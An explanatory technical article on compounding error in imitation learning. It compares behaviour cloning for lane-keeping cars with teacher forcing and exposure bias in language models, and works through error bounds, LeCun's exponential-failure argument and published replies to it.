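# Compounding error in driving imitation and exposure bias in language models

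## Imitation learning in driving and in language models

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of someone performing it. Engineers have used it to steer vehicles since the late 1980s, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists autonomous driving, robotic control and game playing among the main uses of imitation learning. The paper also notes that next-token prediction, the task used to train large language models, fits the definition. The car learns to copy a driver's steering, and the language model learns to copy what human writers wrote next. After training, both act on their own, and their earlier actions affect the situations they face later.

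The situations an imitation-trained model encounters can differ from the ones in the recordings. Roboticists call this difference covariate shift, and text-generation researchers call it exposure bias. An unfamiliar situation makes another error more likely, and that error can lead to a still less familiar situation. This is called compounding error when the total error grows beyond the error rate per step times the number of steps.

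### A car that copies its driver

In a simple driving task, a car has to stay in its lane. A camera takes a picture many times a second, and a computer turns each picture into a steering angle. The *state* is the car's position in the lane, its heading and the bend of the road ahead. The *action* is the steering angle. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the car observes to its next action. After each action the car moves into a new state, and this change is called a *transition*. A *rollout* is a run in which the policy steers, so its actions affect the states that follow. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in the task. At 25 pictures a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,500. The *expert* is whoever supplies the behaviour to copy, here a human driver, and the *learner* is the policy being trained.

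The simplest way to train such a policy is *behaviour cloning*. An engineer records the expert at work and trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each observation. An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a network that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units, and indicated a steering direction on a row of 30 output units that ran from sharp left to sharp right. It was trained to match the direction in which the human driver was steering at that moment. About five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train it for one type of road, after which it could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

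### The same terms for text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate a passage, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) describe this loop in terms of imitation learning.

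| Term | Lane-keeping car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position, heading and road ahead | The context: all the text so far |
| Action | Steering angle | Next token |
| Transition | The car moves | The token joins the end of the context |
| Policy | From picture to steering angle | From context to next-token probabilities |
| Expert | Human driver | Human writers, or a stronger model |
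| Rollout | A drive under the policy's control | Text that the model generates |

The match is close but not perfect. A camera captures only part of the car's state, while a language model normally has the whole context as its input. Wind and tyre grip affect where a car ends up, whereas adding a token to a text has exactly one result. The outside world does affect a language-model *agent*, which works through tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agent writes a command, and the reply, perhaps a web page or an error message, joins the context as well. For agents, it is often more convenient to count the whole command as one action.

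### One training objective

The counterpart of behaviour cloning for text is *teacher forcing*: the model learns to predict each next token from the true preceding text, never from its own output. The two objectives, each of which training tries to make as small as possible, look like this:

Behaviour cloning: Σₜ E[ ℓ(sₜ, π) ], where the states sₜ come from the expert's runs

Teacher forcing: Σₜ E[ −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ], where the tokens w come from the expert's text

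The sum runs over steps 1 to T, and E stands for an average. In the behaviour-cloning line, π is the policy and ℓ is a penalty for departing from what the expert would do in state sₜ. In the teacher-forcing line, p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer chose, so the penalty grows as p falls.

Behaviour cloning leaves the choice of ℓ open. Arora and colleagues choose the average of log(o/p), where o is the expert's probability for a token and p is the model's. This average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities equal the expert's and positive otherwise. The logarithm equals log o − log p. The −log p term is the teacher-forcing penalty, and the log o term depends only on the expert. The divergence and the teacher-forcing objective therefore differ by a constant, so the same model minimises both.

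Suppose that after a certain context, human writers continue with "road" 70% of the time and "street" 30% of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average teacher-forcing penalty of 0.693 and a divergence of 0.082. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a penalty of 0.611 and a divergence of zero. In both cases, the penalty exceeds the divergence by 0.611. This constant is the entropy of the writers' choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is, and no model can reduce the average penalty below it.

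*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same decomposition for whole sequences and shows that the penalty for a complete response is exactly the sum of the penalties for its tokens, each computed with the recorded text as context. In robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) writes behaviour cloning with the same negative logarithm, with the demonstrated action in place of the token. The identity depends on this choice of ℓ. When a policy outputs a single steering angle, engineers often train it on the squared distance from the driver's angle instead, which changes the penalty but not the rest of the objective.

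The rest includes the source of the states. In both lines above, they come from the expert. What counts in use is a different sum:

Loss in use: Σₜ E[ ℓ(sₜ, π) ], where the states sₜ come from the policy's own rollouts

A learner that copied the expert perfectly would reach the same states as the expert, so its training loss and its loss in use would agree. Real learners make some errors, so the two losses can differ, and a low loss on recorded data is then weak evidence of how a rollout will go. *Physical AI* concludes that low imitation error in robots does not guarantee success in closed-loop operation, where the policy's actions affect the states it encounters next, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover those states.

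### The driver who never leaves the centre

Pomerleau anticipated that the training data would contain no examples of how to "recover from misalignment errors", because the person who trains the network steers down the centre of the road. When the network drives, it may occasionally stray from the centre and have to steer back without having been shown how.

Suppose a shadow on the road makes the network steer slightly too far to the right. A moment later the car is 30 centimetres off centre, and the road appears shifted to the left in the camera image. The recordings contain no such image, so the network was never trained to respond to it. The network may still steer back, since neural networks generalise to some extent. It may also steer straight ahead, as it would for most images of a straight road. The car then keeps its wrong heading and moves towards the verge, and the images resemble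 the recordings less and less.

More hours of the same careful driving would make the initial error rarer but add few examples of how to recover from it. A less careful driver, who drifted and corrected, would have supplied some by accident. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) includes this case in its description of covariate shift, where the learner reaches states that the expert rarely or never visited, or visited only through imperfections in the demonstrations. Pomerleau created the missing examples in software by shifting and rotating the camera images.

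### Exposure bias

Researchers met the same problem when they began training recurrent neural networks, then the standard language models, to write captions and translations. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) pointed out that the model receives the true previous token during training but its own previous token in use. One wrong token can put the model in a state far from any in the training data, where it may make more mistakes. The researchers did not name the problem, and they acknowledged that others in control and reinforcement learning had already noticed it.

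A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the discrepancy *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, because training exposes the model only to real text and never to its own predictions. They also described the model as an agent whose policy picks the next word as its action, and they traced the idea of training on a model's own predictions to earlier work, including a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues on imitation learning. The parallel with driving was thus present from the start, but Arora and colleagues were the first to use the equivalence of the two objectives to apply the error theory of behaviour cloning to text.

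Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. Arora and colleagues cite studies that confirm its influence on generated text and one that casts doubt on it. Longer sequences have also changed the stakes. Ranzato and colleagues had sentences of roughly 10 to 30 words in mind, while the developers of GLM-5, a 2026 model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, fine-tuned it on sequences of up to 202,752 tokens.

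### Mismatch that the policy does not cause

A policy can also meet unfamiliar situations that its own actions did not cause. Pomerleau trained the ALVINN network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, and it drove well in that direction. In the opposite direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other, because it had come to rely on the ditch more than on the road, and the ditch was now on the left. This change between training and use did not result from steering errors, so staying perfectly in the centre would not have prevented the problem.

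Feedback causes both exposure bias in language models and compounding error in driving. An action changes the next input, which affects the next action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) identifies this loop as the root of several classic problems in imitation learning. An engineer can check for it by letting the expert drive while the policy only predicts what the expert will do. If the predictions are poor, the road or the weather has probably changed, or the policy never learned the task properly. If the predictions are good but the car leaves the lane once the policy takes over, the policy's own actions are the more likely cause. In a single drive, a change in the world may cause the first error and feedback the later ones.

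The same distinction applies to text. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of its model Claude Fable 5.1. If a user asks about an event in July, the world has changed since the cutoff, and this mismatch exists before the model generates any tokens. Exposure bias can arise only from the tokens the model then generates.

Imitation can fail even in familiar states. *Physical AI* distinguishes covariate shift from errors in fitting the recorded actions and from the averaging of distinct strategies. If half the drivers pass a pothole on the left and half on the right, a policy that predicts the average steering angle drives through it.

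### Which stages of training are imitation

Developers train a current language-model agent in several stages, and the earlier ones are imitation. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text and code, about 27 trillion tokens according to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026). Many developers then add *mid-training* on long documents and recorded agent runs, which *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts at hundreds of billions of tokens for frontier coding models. Next comes *supervised fine-tuning* on demonstrations of desired behaviour: conversations, worked solutions, and runs in which an agent completes a task with tools. In all these stages the model learns to predict recorded tokens from recorded contexts, so they are behaviour cloning. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the attempts that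 earn a reward more likely. GLM-5 went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use. Its final stage was *on-policy distillation*, in which the learner generates text and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token. This is also imitation, but in contexts that the learner produced. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on-policy distillation entirely replaced one reinforcement-learning stage, though the developers still used reinforcement learning to train specialist models before the distillation.

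The expert also changes between training stages. In pretraining it is mostly the people who wrote the text. In fine-tuning for agent tasks it is often a stronger model or a scripted policy, and *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes collecting runs from these as a common approach. Human demonstrations can be expensive, as *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out, while synthetic ones inherit the teacher's biases and cover only what the teacher covers. A stronger model that rarely makes mistakes, like Pomerleau's careful driver, gives the learner few examples of recovery. The developers of GLM-5 partly addressed this in fine-tuning by keeping the erroneous segments of recorded runs in the context but excluding them from the loss, so that the model could learn the corrections without copying the mistakes.

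## How a small error rate grows over a long task

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a policy can do in use than its error rate on recorded data suggests. The bound on the learner's extra error grows with the square of the length of the task, so at the same error rate, a task ten times as long can produce up to a hundred times as much error.

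### The quadratic bound

Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the chance that the learner would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the T steps of an expert's run. Suppose each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the car is out of its lane and 0 otherwise. The bound limits how much the learner's average total penalty per run can exceed the expert's. Its proof splits each run at the learner's first error.

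Until its first error, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert also visits, and the measured error rate applies. If εₜ is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first error falls at step t is at most εₜ.

After that error, the learner may be in states that no demonstration covers, and ε carries no information about what it does there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possible positions of the first error gives:

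Extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε

The last equality holds because the εₜ average to ε, so they sum to Tε. One factor of T counts the steps where the first error can happen, and the other counts the steps that this error can spoil.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half the bound. The sum reaches the full T²ε only if the errors come at the very start. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from the earlier paper in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εT)J* + T²ε, where J* is the expert's cost. A learner would have this cost if it went wrong at the first step with probability εT and then incurred a cost of 1 at every step.

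For text, Arora and colleagues add a lower end to the range, placing the extra loss between Tε and T²ε. The lower end assumes the error rate stays at ε wherever the learner goes, so one error does not make the next more likely. It is better read as a reference point than as a strict minimum, because a learner could make fewer than Tε errors if its first error led to an easier situation.

Some simple tasks come close to the upper end of the range. In his lecture notes *Imitation Learning*, Vodrahalli (2017) describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button is the number shown in a picture. In later rounds, a picture of 0 means that the correct button is the same as in the round before, and a picture of 1 means that it is the other one. The expert never errs, so in the demonstrations the last button pressed is always the last correct button, and a learner can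 play perfectly by treating its own last press as correct. After a single slip, the same rule gives the wrong button in every round until the learner slips again.

Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence task of this kind: T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/4ε + 1/2. At an error rate ε of one in a thousand, it gives 4.7 mistakes in T = 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

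### A worked example

Suppose a learner has an error rate of ε = 0.001. At 25 frames a second, 100 steps take four seconds of driving and 1,000 steps take 40. The expected number of wrong steps depends on what happens after an error.

| After an error | Wrong steps in 100 | Wrong steps in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The next step is as safe as any other | 0.1 | 1 |
| The learner is back on track after five wrong steps | about 0.5 | about 5 |
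| Every later step is wrong too | about 4.9 | about 368 |

The total in the first row is εT. In the second row, each error makes five steps wrong instead of one, so the total is about 5εT. In the third, step t is right only if the learner has made no errors through that step, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. The probability that step t is wrong is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, and summing this over all T steps gives the totals in that row.

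Making a run ten times as long multiplies the number of wrong steps by ten in the first two rows and by about 75 in the third. The three learners differ only in how many wrong steps an error leads to. All three are equally accurate on the expert's states, and each completes 90% of 100-step runs and 37% of 1,000-step runs without an error.

A learner that cannot recover from errors needs a much lower error rate to make up for it. Halving the third learner's error rate reduces its wrong steps in 1,000 from 368 to 213. To match the 5 wrong steps of the learner that recovers, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate. The learner that recovers would still have fewer than 50 wrong steps if it made errors ten times as often.

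### The recoverability parameter

A policy can recover from an error only if the situation still allows recovery and the policy can carry it out. The recoverability parameter, μ, measures the first condition.

Let Qₜ(s, a) be the total reward to expect from step t onwards if someone takes action a in state s and the expert acts at every step after that. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define μ as the largest possible shortfall from a single action:

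μ = max over s, a and t of [ Qₜ(s, expert's action) − Qₜ(s, a) ], or 0 if no action falls short

So μ is the most reward one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The name can be misleading, because a large μ means poor recovery. Ross and colleagues used the same quantity, which they called u, but expressed it in costs instead of rewards.

The proof compares a series of imaginary runs in which the learner drives first and the expert then takes over. In run 0 the expert drives the whole way, in run 1 the learner drives for one step, and in run T the learner drives for all T steps. The learner's extra cost is the difference in cost between run T and run 0, which equals the sum of the T differences between neighbouring runs.

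Neighbouring runs are easy to compare. In runs t − 1 and t, the learner drives the first t − 1 steps, so both reach the same states with the same probabilities. At step t the expert acts in one and the learner in the other, and from then on the expert drives in both. The difference between them is therefore the difference in Q between the expert's action and the learner's. It is zero when the two actions agree and at most μ when they do not. Let ε′ be the chance of disagreement, averaged over the steps of the learner's own runs. Then:

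Extra cost ≤ Σₜ μ · P(learner and expert disagree at step t) = με′T

The horizon now appears in the bound once instead of twice, but the bound depends on ε′ rather than ε. Behaviour cloning makes ε small on the expert's states but doesn't limit ε′, which could be close to 1 after the first error. Training on states that the learner itself reaches makes ε′ small directly. The DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues does this by having the expert give the right action in those states. With μ = 5 and ε′ = 0.001, the bound for 1,000 steps is 5, in line with the second row of the table.

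Ross and colleagues describe two cases in which μ is small. If the cost counts only disagreements with the expert, μ is at most 1, because the disagreements end once the expert takes over. If the expert can return within a few steps to roughly where it would have been, μ stays about the same however long the task is. Keeping a car in its lane is usually like this, because a human driver who finds the car 30 centimetres off centre steers back within a second or two.

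At the other extreme, μ is as large as T when a wrong first action ruins every remaining step whatever the expert does, as when the car drops into a ditch at the first bend. The bound is then ε′T², so training on the learner's own states has no better guarantee than behaviour cloning. Because μ is a maximum, a single ditch can determine its value for a whole route, although the theorem of Ross and colleagues counts only the states that the learner has some chance of reaching.

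When μ is small, recovery is possible, but the learner does not automatically know how to recover. Pomerleau's road had a small μ for most of its length, but the network could not learn from the recordings how to correct the van's drift. Training on the states the learner itself reaches helps most in such cases. However, Foster and colleagues show that even behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth under some conditions, if the loss is chosen suitably.

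### LeCun's argument

The best-known argument of this kind about language models comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. In a 2023 thread, reposted on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he let e be the probability that any generated token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, or (1 − ε)ᵀ in the notation used so far. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem. He concluded that language models should stop being *autoregressive*, which means generating text token by token.

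LeCun repeated the formula on slides for a seminar at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the slides described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Under the formula, the chance of a correct answer falls quickly as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 200 tokens 13% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses this as a half-life, with the chance of a correct answer halving about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about every 700 at 0.1%.

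By the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) adopt LeCun's assumptions for illustration and calculate that a model with accuracy p per step has probability s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% extends the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

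On either reading, (1 − ε)ᵀ is the probability of a run without any errors, which was the same for all three learners in the worked example. Treating it as the probability of *success* requires assuming that no error can be repaired. The argument also assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

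### Whether errors are independent

How much the argument relies on errors being independent depends on how ε is defined. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, formalize the argument by assuming that there is one correct answer and that the model gets each token wrong with probability about ε when all the tokens before it are correct. The probability of an exact match is then about (1 − ε)ᵀ. This version requires the error rate after correct tokens to stay constant, but not independence, because what happens after the first error does not affect the calculation.

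If ε is instead the average error rate over everything the model generates, including the text after an error, the share of error-free answers depends on whether errors are independent. If 1% of all tokens are wrong and answers are 100 tokens long, independent errors leave 37% of answers error-free. If the errors come in bunches of ten, only one answer in ten contains any, so 90% are error-free. Clustered errors therefore leave more answers error-free than LeCun's formula predicts for the same average error rate.

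Clustering also makes the damaged answers worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each error raises the chance of later ones, so that the error rate at step t is roughly ε(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where c is the strength of the effect. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate at step 100 is 2.7 times the rate at the start. The paper offers the model as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

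Sinha and colleagues tested the effect by having models keep a running sum and editing the record of their earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. Later accuracy fell as the mistakes increased. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, so it is not a fixed property of autoregressive models.

Errors are approximately independent in some narrow tasks. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines a type of carrying mistake that language models make when adding long numbers. For some models, but not others, the share of correct answers matches (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of places in the sum where the mistake can occur. Even when the formula fits, n counts these places rather than tokens, so a long answer with few of them can be quite reliable.

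In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general reply. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and the rest, which grammar and context make easy to predict. The probability of a correct answer becomes (1 − e_key)ᵏ(1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

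Concentrating the errors on key tokens does not by itself refute LeCun's formula. For 1,000 tokens with an average error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a 37% chance of a correct answer. Putting all the errors on 90 key tokens also gives 37%, because each key token is then about eleven times as likely to be wrong as the average token. The reply works only if longer answers contain a smaller share of key tokens. If the number of key tokens, k, grows with the logarithm of the answer's length, reliability falls as a power of length rather than exponentially. If k stops growing and errors on the ordinary tokens become negligible, reliability levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues present the slower growth of k as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

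### Whether errors can be repaired

The second premise is partly a matter of definition. If a token exits the tree of correct answers, then by definition there is no correct way to continue. A model that writes a wrong intermediate sum and corrects it two lines later has not exited the tree, provided that the corrected answer counts as correct. Under this definition, e covers only fatal errors, so it can't be estimated directly from how often a model makes mistakes. If e is instead the rate of all mistakes, the formula needs the separate assumption that models never correct them.

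That claim is not true in general. In a discussion of the 2023 forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one reply, which Arbuzov and colleagues credit to the writer Gwern, pointed to models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model can write down a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. The probability of error then rises and falls within one text, whereas LeCun's formula only allows it to rise.

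Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step a run that is on track leaves it with probability ε, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. The chance of being off track after t steps is:

ε/(ε + r) · (1 − (1 − ε − r)ᵗ)

With r = 0 this becomes LeCun's formula, and at ε = 0.001 the chance of being off track after 1,000 steps is 63%. At the same ε, if a repair takes five steps on average (r = 0.2), the chance levels off at 0.5%. Even if a repair takes 100 steps on average, the chance never exceeds about 9%. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but does not report results.

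The repair can also come from outside the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a model with a low error rate at each step may have learned a good plan even if it fails to carry it out, and that a program around the model could check each step, go back after an error and try again. With a perfect checker and ε = 0.001, a 1,000-step task would take about 1,001 single-step attempts. Majority voting over several answers is a cruder repair. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from it on a set of school mathematics problems. Voting works when the samples go wrong in different ways, but fails when the model lacks a fact and every sample contains the same error.

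A model's own checks are less dependable. One participant in the *Contra LeCun* thread had GPT-4, a 2023 model, play chess by analysing the position, proposing three legal moves, choosing one and then verifying that it was legal. The model played well for most of the game but lost track of the pieces. It proposed three illegal moves, chose one and wrongly confirmed that it was legal, because the check relied on the same mistaken picture of the board as the move. An ordinary chess program would have rejected the move at once.

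In the podcast interview, Fridman asked LeCun whether training on mostly true text might exert a "gravitational pull towards the truth". LeCun said it does not, because developers can fine-tune a model on the questions that most people ask but cannot cover the enormous number of other possible prompts. This is a reason to expect errors on unusual prompts, which already differ from the training data before the model generates anything. It does not explain why a model could not recover from a mistake in the middle of an ordinary answer.

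A commenter called Razied made a stronger case for LeCun's side by comparing the problem to behaviour cloning. Razied blamed the training data rather than token-by-token generation, arguing that a model that had seen many of its own mistakes followed by corrections would stay coherent for a long time. Razied also argued that generated text becomes exponentially less probable, compared with human text, as it gets longer. The post's author replied that improbable text can still make sense, since two human writers with slightly different habits would show the same exponential gap without either being incoherent.

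Razied later softened the claim and suggested that each ability has its own limit. Grammar may never break down, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text. Razied expected the most trouble with texts such as scientific papers, whose authors think in private and publish few examples of correcting mistakes.

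## When errors stay small and when they grow exponentially

The quadratic bound takes the learner's error rate as given. The loss, the policies the model can represent, and the type of action all affect how low training can push that rate and how much harm the remaining errors do. An action can be a choice from a list, like a token, or a number, like a steering angle. Researchers worked out much of this in 2024 and 2025, and the results for text differ sharply from those for steering.

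### Why log loss controls whole runs

The teacher-forcing penalty is also called *log loss*. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total penalty for a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose every recorded action in the recorded states. The probability of the whole run also includes the transitions, but these are the same for every policy, so minimising log loss selects the policy under which the recorded runs are most probable. This lets Foster and colleagues apply standard results on maximum-likelihood estimation to whole runs instead of single steps.

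Their guarantee concerns the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

D² = Σ (√P_expert − √P_learner)²

The sum covers all possible runs, and the two terms are the probability of a run when the expert acts and its probability when the learner acts. D² is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if the expert and the learner never produce the same run. If the expert always produces the same run and the learner reproduces it 90% of the time, D² is about 0.10.

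Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner satisfies:

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.034, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 100,000. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so the bound for networks needs a measure of complexity other than the number of policies. For a simple class of models with d parameters, the bound is roughly d/n.

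The next step turns this distance into a bound on lost reward. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and let p be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the two share the same states until the first departure, so p is the same whether the expert drives while the learner only predicts, or the learner drives. A run without a departure loses nothing, and a run with one loses at most R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. Foster and colleagues show that p is at most 4D², which gives:

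Extra cost ≤ R·p ≤ 4R·D² ≤ 8R log(|Π|/δ) / n

In the example with a million policies, the learner loses at most about 0.13R.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which uses the error rate per step, ε, while the new bound uses the error rate per run, p. For example, if runs last 1,000 steps, each step has a penalty of at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert in 1% of runs, the extra cost is at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If each of those runs contains a single error, ε is 0.00001 and T²ε is also 10. If the learner disagrees with the expert at every step of those runs, ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 10,000, although the extra cost is still at most 10. Log loss limits p directly, however the errors are spread.

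The bound can still depend on the horizon T through R. If a run receives one score at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on T. If each step can lose up to 1 point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than to its square.

### What the guarantee requires

The set Π must contain the expert's policy, a condition called *realizability*, and the complexity of Π must not grow with the horizon. That complexity usually stays fixed when a model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. A learner with a separate policy for each step must fit T policies, so log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic growth returns for tasks with a penalty at each step.

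The choice of loss matters mainly when training is imperfect. If all the candidate policies are deterministic and one of them is the expert's, minimising the number of wrong actions gives a guarantee similar to that of log loss. But if training stops slightly short of the minimum, the factor of T can reappear. With log loss, ending slightly above the minimum total loss per run adds a term that does not depend on T.

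Under the same conditions, a learner that can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches still cannot improve the worst-case dependence on the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove this with a two-state problem in which the recoverability parameter, μ, is only 1. They still expect such advice to help in practice, for reasons other than the horizon.

The guarantee is weaker for a stochastic expert, one that may act differently in the same state, as human writers do. The bound on lost reward then shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs instead of twice as many. When every step has its own reward, the number of runs required can grow as T². For example, the expert's first action might be a coin toss with slightly unequal odds, whose result fixes the reward at every later step. A learner whose odds are off by Δ loses about ΔT, so Δ must be about 1/T to keep the loss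 below a fixed amount. Each run contains only one toss, so estimating the odds that precisely takes on the order of T² runs.

The growth is linear again if no single action can raise or lower the later reward by more than a fixed amount. If a text receives only one score, the bound also doesn't depend on the horizon for stochastic experts.

### Four experiments on length

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural-network experts. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert but started from random parameters, so it could represent the expert exactly. They kept the number of recorded runs fixed as the runs got longer, and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward did not grow with length.

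| Task | What the learner does | Effect of longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Moves the joints of a simulated walking figure | Almost none from 50 to 500 steps |
| BeamRider | Plays an Atari shooting game | Slightly smaller losses from 50 to 500 steps |
| Car | Changes lanes on a grid to avoid obstacles | Slightly larger losses |
| Dyck | Closes a sequence of open brackets in the right order | Clearly larger losses |

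The improvement in BeamRider may come from the extra data, since a run of 500 steps contains ten times as many examples as a run of 50. In Dyck, the language task, a small GPT-2 model writes brackets one at a time and scores 1 if the finished sequence is valid. Foster and colleagues attribute the larger losses on Dyck to the difficulty of the task, because closing longer sequences requires a more complex expert. As evidence, they show that the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices grew with length. This product is only a rough proxy for complexity, but the explanation fits the theory, which rules out growth with T only if the policy's complexity stays fixed.

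In the walking task, policies trained with log loss and with squared error performed about equally well, but log loss on held-out recordings predicted a policy's reward better than squared error did. Some policies trained with squared error earned quite different rewards despite having nearly the same held-out loss.

### When the model cannot represent the expert

These experiments were designed so that the learner could represent the expert. No one knows whether a language model of a given size can represent the way people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies *misspecification*, in which the expert lies outside the set of policies available to the learner. This can arise when developers distil a large model into a small one, or when a robot's input covers only the present moment but the expert's choices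 depend on the past.

The best that training can then do is to find the available policy closest to the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how far it falls short with an approximation factor C:

D²(learner) ≤ C · D²(best available policy) + sampling error

The sampling error disappears as the data grows, but C does not. With log loss, C can grow in proportion to T even with unlimited data.

Suppose each prompt has one correct answer and training must produce one of two models. Model A gives every correct token a probability of 1 on 999 out of 1,000 prompts, but only 0.5 on the remaining prompt. Model B gives the first correct token of every answer a probability of 0.6 and all later correct tokens a probability of 1.

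| | Wrong answers | Average log loss, 100 tokens | Average log loss, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | about 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Model B | 40% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Model A is far better for answers of both 100 and 1,000 tokens. It has the lower log loss at 100 tokens, but model B has the lower log loss at 1,000. Log loss adds a penalty for every token, even though an answer can only be wrong once, so a rare failure weighs more heavily in log loss as answers get longer.

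Changing the penalty per token does not remove the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a result they call the next-token prediction barrier: for any method that fits a policy one step at a time, there is a case in which C is at least proportional to T. The proof uses a separate policy for each step, which a transformer does not, and the best available policy in it has a D² of only 2⁻ᵀ. For a long text, that error is negligible even when multiplied by T. The theorem therefore rules out a better general guarantee for next-token objectives, but it does not show that long texts must go badly wrong. The result for log loss alone is more worrying because it also covers cases where the best policy's error is large enough to matter.

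The effect on quality is also smaller than the factor T implies. If texts are scored from 0 to 1, the learner's average score is at most D below the expert's. For a given best available policy, D grows only with the square root of C, so a hundredfold increase in C raises D tenfold.

Better methods exist in principle, such as the ρ-estimator. It compares the probabilities that pairs of candidate policies give to whole runs, and limits how much any single run can count. In the invented example, this limit would stop the one bad prompt in 1,000 from outweighing all the others. The ρ-estimator keeps C constant at any length, but it is impractical for large models because using it requires finding the policy that does best against its strongest rival.

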